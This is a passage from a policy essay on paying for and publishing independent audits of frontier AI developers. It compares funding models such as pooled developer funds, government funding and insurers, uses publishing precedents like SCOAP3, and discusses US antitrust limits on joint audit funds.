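The DSA takes a better approach, because it combines vetted access to data with compulsory publication of audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) explains that large platforms must publish their risk assessments, independent audit reports and responses to the audits. It describes these documents as lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press has built a public library that lets anyone search them with an AI assistant, without a licence. The Act lets platforms remove confidential information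 from the published versions, but regulators receive the complete reports.

Some of that confidential information can never safely be public. A restricted licence would be a clear gain for this material, because the realistic alternative is that no outside researcher reads it. For example, an audit report might contain a partial recipe for a dangerous pathogen, which only a few vetted biologists could be allowed to read. It might also include interviews in which a company's staff criticise their managers and could lose their jobs if identified.

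The agreement could therefore allow the host to hold only passages that a reviewer had already accepted as legitimate redactions. The developer would have to publish everything else first, and each restricted passage would become public when its redaction expired. The host could also report each year what share of the average audit report remained restricted. If that share rose from 10% to 40% after the licence began, without a similar rise in dangerous material, the universities would have good reason not to renew it.

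## Who would pay, and whether developers may agree on it

In the publishing half of a read-and-publish agreement, universities pay the publisher for an article, which anyone can then read for free. The equivalent in AI would be a common fund that developers pay into. The fund would hire evaluators, who would publish their reports for free. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine, but a voluntary fund could collapse if a large developer left. US antitrust law probably allows rivals to pay for audits jointly, provided they don't also agree on prices or on how fast to release models.

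### Four possible payers

| Who pays | Independence | Stability | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer examined | Weak, because the developer can hire someone more lenient next time | Lasts as long as the developer wants to be evaluated | Evaluators that the developer doesn't choose |
| A pool of developers | Better, if the fund chooses the evaluators | Depends on members staying, unless the law makes them pay | Developers that don't join |
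| Government | Independent of developers' money, but exposed to political pressure | Changes with budgets and elections | Possibly the public, if officials keep the findings |
| Readers | Independent of developers' money | Poor, because there are few readers | Anyone who can't afford the price |

Having companies pay their own examiners has gone badly wrong before. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give the top rating. Securities backed by risky mortgages therefore got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

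There are too few readers for their fees to replace the developers' money. If 500 researchers split the cost of a $60 million-a-year audit programme, each would pay $120,000 a year.

Governments could afford to pay. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million, with over 100 technical staff. But a government that pays for an evaluation can also keep the results private, as American officials reportedly did when they told CAISI to pause its public reports. Joint funding by government and industry could limit the influence of either. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and has separate committees to evaluate its projects independently of both.

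In an appendix on alternatives to having the audited company pay, Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers, business customers in high-risk sectors and levies on the whole industry. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. An insurer would therefore want an accurate report, but it would have little reason to publish one that rival insurers could use to set their own premiums. If insurers paid, audits might improve, but outside researchers might never see them.

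The appendix recommends no particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool contributed. But it suggests that a fund should choose the evaluators and check their work as well as pay them.

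An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access to the next model, and may have personal ties to them. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of its closeness to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a board member of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says the board member joined after the investigation ended. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, says that having evaluators work alongside a developer's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A common fund would not remove the dependence on access or the personal ties, though it could rotate evaluators between developers.

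### Anthropic's agreement with Faculty

The most prominent recent example of a developer paying its own evaluator began on 18 September 2026, when Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation.

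Anthropic pays for the work directly because, as Stanciuc reported, the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. This is a reasonable excuse for the first contract, but it would be much weaker if someone set up a credible fund and Anthropic declined to join.

Accenture has ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could worry its own clients. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to follow a similar rule. Accenture's situation is somewhat different because it buys from Anthropic as well as working for it, but a fund that chose evaluators should treat both relationships as conflicts of interest.

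Anthropic's planned investment also shows that money need not be the main obstacle to a common fund. The investment of a billion dollars over five years averages $200 million a year. Some of that will go on training and hiring, but a third of it would cover a $60 million programme.

### Two designs for a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels of the time, that was about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

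The Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. This would be quick, but it would give the developers' own association a large say in a fund meant to be independent of them. The formula also needs care because a developer that rents its computing power has less capital spending than one that builds data centres, so it could owe much less for an equally capable model.

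Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers pay. Their closest model is the body that oversees American financial auditors, which collects compulsory fees from public companies and can take legal action against those that don't pay. They contrast this with the trust that Meta set up for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put in $130 million that it could not take back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would benefit from guaranteed funding. Still, the weakness they identify is real, because a donor can refuse to give more.

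Neither proposal would give outside researchers free access to full reports. Koivula and Tlaie don't discuss who would read the assessments. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and an oversight body would receive the full findings. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations, along with general lessons from many evaluations. An outside researcher would learn little more from that statement than from a good summary.

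To serve readers, a fund would have to make publication a condition of every contract it paid for. A small organisation that wants access to a model may accept a developer's right to approve its report, but a fund that hires all the evaluators could refuse to hire any on those terms. Developers would know about the publication clause when they joined. The contract would also need to set a minimum level of access, as a law on publication would.

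### Two publishing precedents for collective payment

Publishing has two well-known arrangements in which a group pays so that everyone can read. SCOAP3, based at the physics laboratory CERN, has paid for open access in particle physics since 2014. Some 3,000 libraries and other organisations in more than 40 countries take part. Publishers lowered their subscription prices, and libraries put the savings into a central fund that pays the publishers, so authors pay nothing.

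SCOAP3 can't punish free riders by excluding them, because even if a library contributes nothing, its users can still read the articles and its university's physicists can still publish in the journals. SCOAP3 asks each country for a contribution based on its share of the field's papers, with an allowance for poorer countries, and relies on national organisations to collect the money. The arrangement works partly because particle physicists already cooperate closely across borders and partly because the libraries were already paying for the journals.

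Subscribe-to-open handles free riders differently. Annual Reviews, a non-profit publisher that pioneered the model, asks its subscribers to renew. If enough do, it opens that year's articles to everyone. Otherwise only subscribers can read them. It repeats the offer each year, so a library that cancels in the hope that others will pay risks losing access. The threat is weaker for a small library, whose cancellation would hardly affect the total.

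An audit fund could copy the threshold. For example, developers might owe their contributions only if companies with 80% of the industry's revenue sign up. This would reassure a developer that feared paying for audits while its largest rival paid nothing.

But the threshold works in publishing because libraries want the journals, so a library that cancels loses something it values if the subscribe-to-open offer fails. A developer that dislikes outside scrutiny would be glad to see an audit fund fail, and a threshold could let it stop everybody's audits by leaving. A threshold would suit developers that want audits and worry only about unequal costs, but reluctant developers would need pressure from customers, insurers or the law.

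### Sixty million dollars and six developers

Suppose a fund needs $60 million a year and six developers join. The table compares equal contributions with contributions proportional to revenue, using invented figures. The last two columns show what each remaining developer would pay if developer B left and the others kept the budget at $60 million.

| Developer | Annual AI revenue | Equal share | Share by revenue | Equal share without B | Share by revenue without B |
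|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $10m | $30m | $12m | $45m |
| B | $40 billion | $10m | $20m | – | – |
| C | $10 billion | $10m | $5m | $12m | $7.5m |
| D | $6 billion | $10m | $3m | $12m | $4.5m |
| E | $3 billion | $10m | $1.5m | $12m | $2.25m |
| F | $1 billion | $10m | $0.5m | $12m | $0.75m |

Equal shares are simple, and no developer can claim to be the fund's main supporter. But F would pay 1% of its revenue, while A would pay less than 0.02%. F might reasonably stay out, although a small company with a powerful model may need an audit as much as a large company does. If shares are proportional to revenue, every developer pays 0.05% of its revenue, and F's bill falls to half a million dollars.

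The disadvantage of revenue shares is that if B leaves, the remaining bills rise by 50%, compared with 20% under equal shares, and A provides three-quarters of the money. If A then left as well, C's bill would reach $30 million, six times what it originally agreed to pay. C would probably leave before that happened. A could also threaten to leave unless it got gentler evaluators, which would bring back much of the dependence that the fund was supposed to remove.

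The fund could save money by no longer auditing B. If those audits cost $8 million, the other five developers would have to cover the remaining $52 million, and their bills would rise by 30% under revenue shares or 4% under equal shares. Researchers would have no new reports on B, the second-largest developer. They could still read the free reports on the other five, and B could read them too and would learn from its rivals' mistakes.

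Some of this risk is avoidable. Members could pay a year in advance and give two years' notice before leaving, and the fund could build a reserve. The fund would then have time to find new money if B left. It could also keep examining B's public products and say in its reports that B had stopped contributing. With only six possible members, everyone would notice who had left, so embarrassment might discourage a developer from leaving more than it would discourage one library among thousands.

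### What payment per report would reward

A fund also has to decide what it is paying evaluators for. A fixed price per report would be easy to administer, but it would reward quantity, as the fee per article does in the German publishing contracts.

$60 million would buy 120 reports at $500,000 each. Suppose an evaluator's staff can carry out either ten short tests or two long investigations in a year. The short tests would bring in $5 million and the investigations $1 million. The evaluator would then have more reason to run the same standard test on every new model, or to split one investigation into several reports, than to spend six months finding out whether a developer's monitoring works.

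If the fund paid only on publication, an evaluator short of cash might also accept a developer's redactions to avoid a delay. If the fund charged each developer the cost of the reports about it, the developer would save money by having fewer written.

The fund should instead pay for an agreed piece of work, whatever the findings, and hold back part of the fee until the evaluator publishes a complete report with every redaction marked. Kalkar and colleagues suggest matching payments to the expertise and workload that each evaluation needs. They would also set aside a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. An evaluator that knew another team might repeat its work would have less to gain from rushing. Paying evaluators for their time can encourage slow work, so the contracts would still need deadlines.

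### What rivals may agree to pay for

A common fund requires competitors to make an agreement, which can break the law even when their purpose is good. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts typically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, without examining the effects in detail. For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

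An agreement to finance independent audits would probably fall under the rule of reason, because it doesn't have to limit what any developer sells or charges. It could also help competition by making it easier for customers to compare products and by giving small developers audits they couldn't otherwise afford.

Several additions would make the fund riskier:

- **Prices to customers.** Developers could not safely agree to recover the cost through a common surcharge on subscriptions. Felstead warns that even a promise not to undercut each other in order to pay for safety work could count as price fixing.
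- **Fees to evaluators.** Competing buyers can break the law by agreeing on what they will pay a supplier. An independent administrator should therefore set the fees.
- **Confidential information.** Shares by revenue require revenue figures, and audits reveal much more. The administrator would have to keep both from rival developers, apart from what appears in the published reports.
- **Release dates.** A promise that all members would stop work when one model failed an audit could restrict output.

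Felstead discusses a scheme of this last kind, in which developers use the same outside auditor and each agrees to pause certain work if the auditor finds a dangerous model at any of them. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers defend the scheme, but one company's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products. A fund that only paid for and published audits would avoid this problem, because each developer could decide for itself how to respond.

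### The slowdown lawsuit and the request for a waiver

Developers have reason to be nervous about any joint agreement on safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

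These are allegations, and the claim is about the pace of development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. A fund that left release decisions to each developer would not create the harm they describe. A fund might create that harm if its members agreed to release nothing until its evaluators had finished, since a shortage of evaluators would then delay everyone's models. The case also shows that customers can sue, so a developer can't rely entirely on regulators' goodwill.

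In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Amodei's request shows that he saw some legal risk in talks between rivals, but not that a common audit fund needs a waiver, or that a waiver for conversations would cover payments.

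Asking for a much broader antitrust exemption could make a modest fund harder to defend politically. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some senators were more sympathetic, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to put an exemption into law. But the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers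 already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Similarly, most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

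The answers to the Chamber's question make it harder to argue that an audit fund must wait for Congress. If existing law can deal with some cooperation over releases, it can probably deal with shared payments for audits. The answers don't settle whether such a fund is legal, though, because the question concerned a riskier kind of agreement.

One expert doubted that regulators, and perhaps courts, are allowed to excuse harm to competition because an agreement makes people safer. Developers defending a fund would therefore do better to avoid that harm, and to emphasise benefits such as cheaper audits and better-informed customers, than to rely on the importance of AI safety.

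They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as several of the experts recommended. The companies would describe the fund, including its fees, governance and handling of secrets, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge it. General guidance may also come. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that the department and the FTC were updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked them to include clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An example of an acceptable audit fund would help developers more than a general statement in favour of safety. However, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue despite a letter or new guidelines.

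A compulsory levy would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because developers would be paying it to comply with the law, not because they had agreed with each other to pay. It would also stop B from leaving. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. If the state reads those words strictly, a developer may be unable to pay its auditor directly, and a common fund would be one way to comply.
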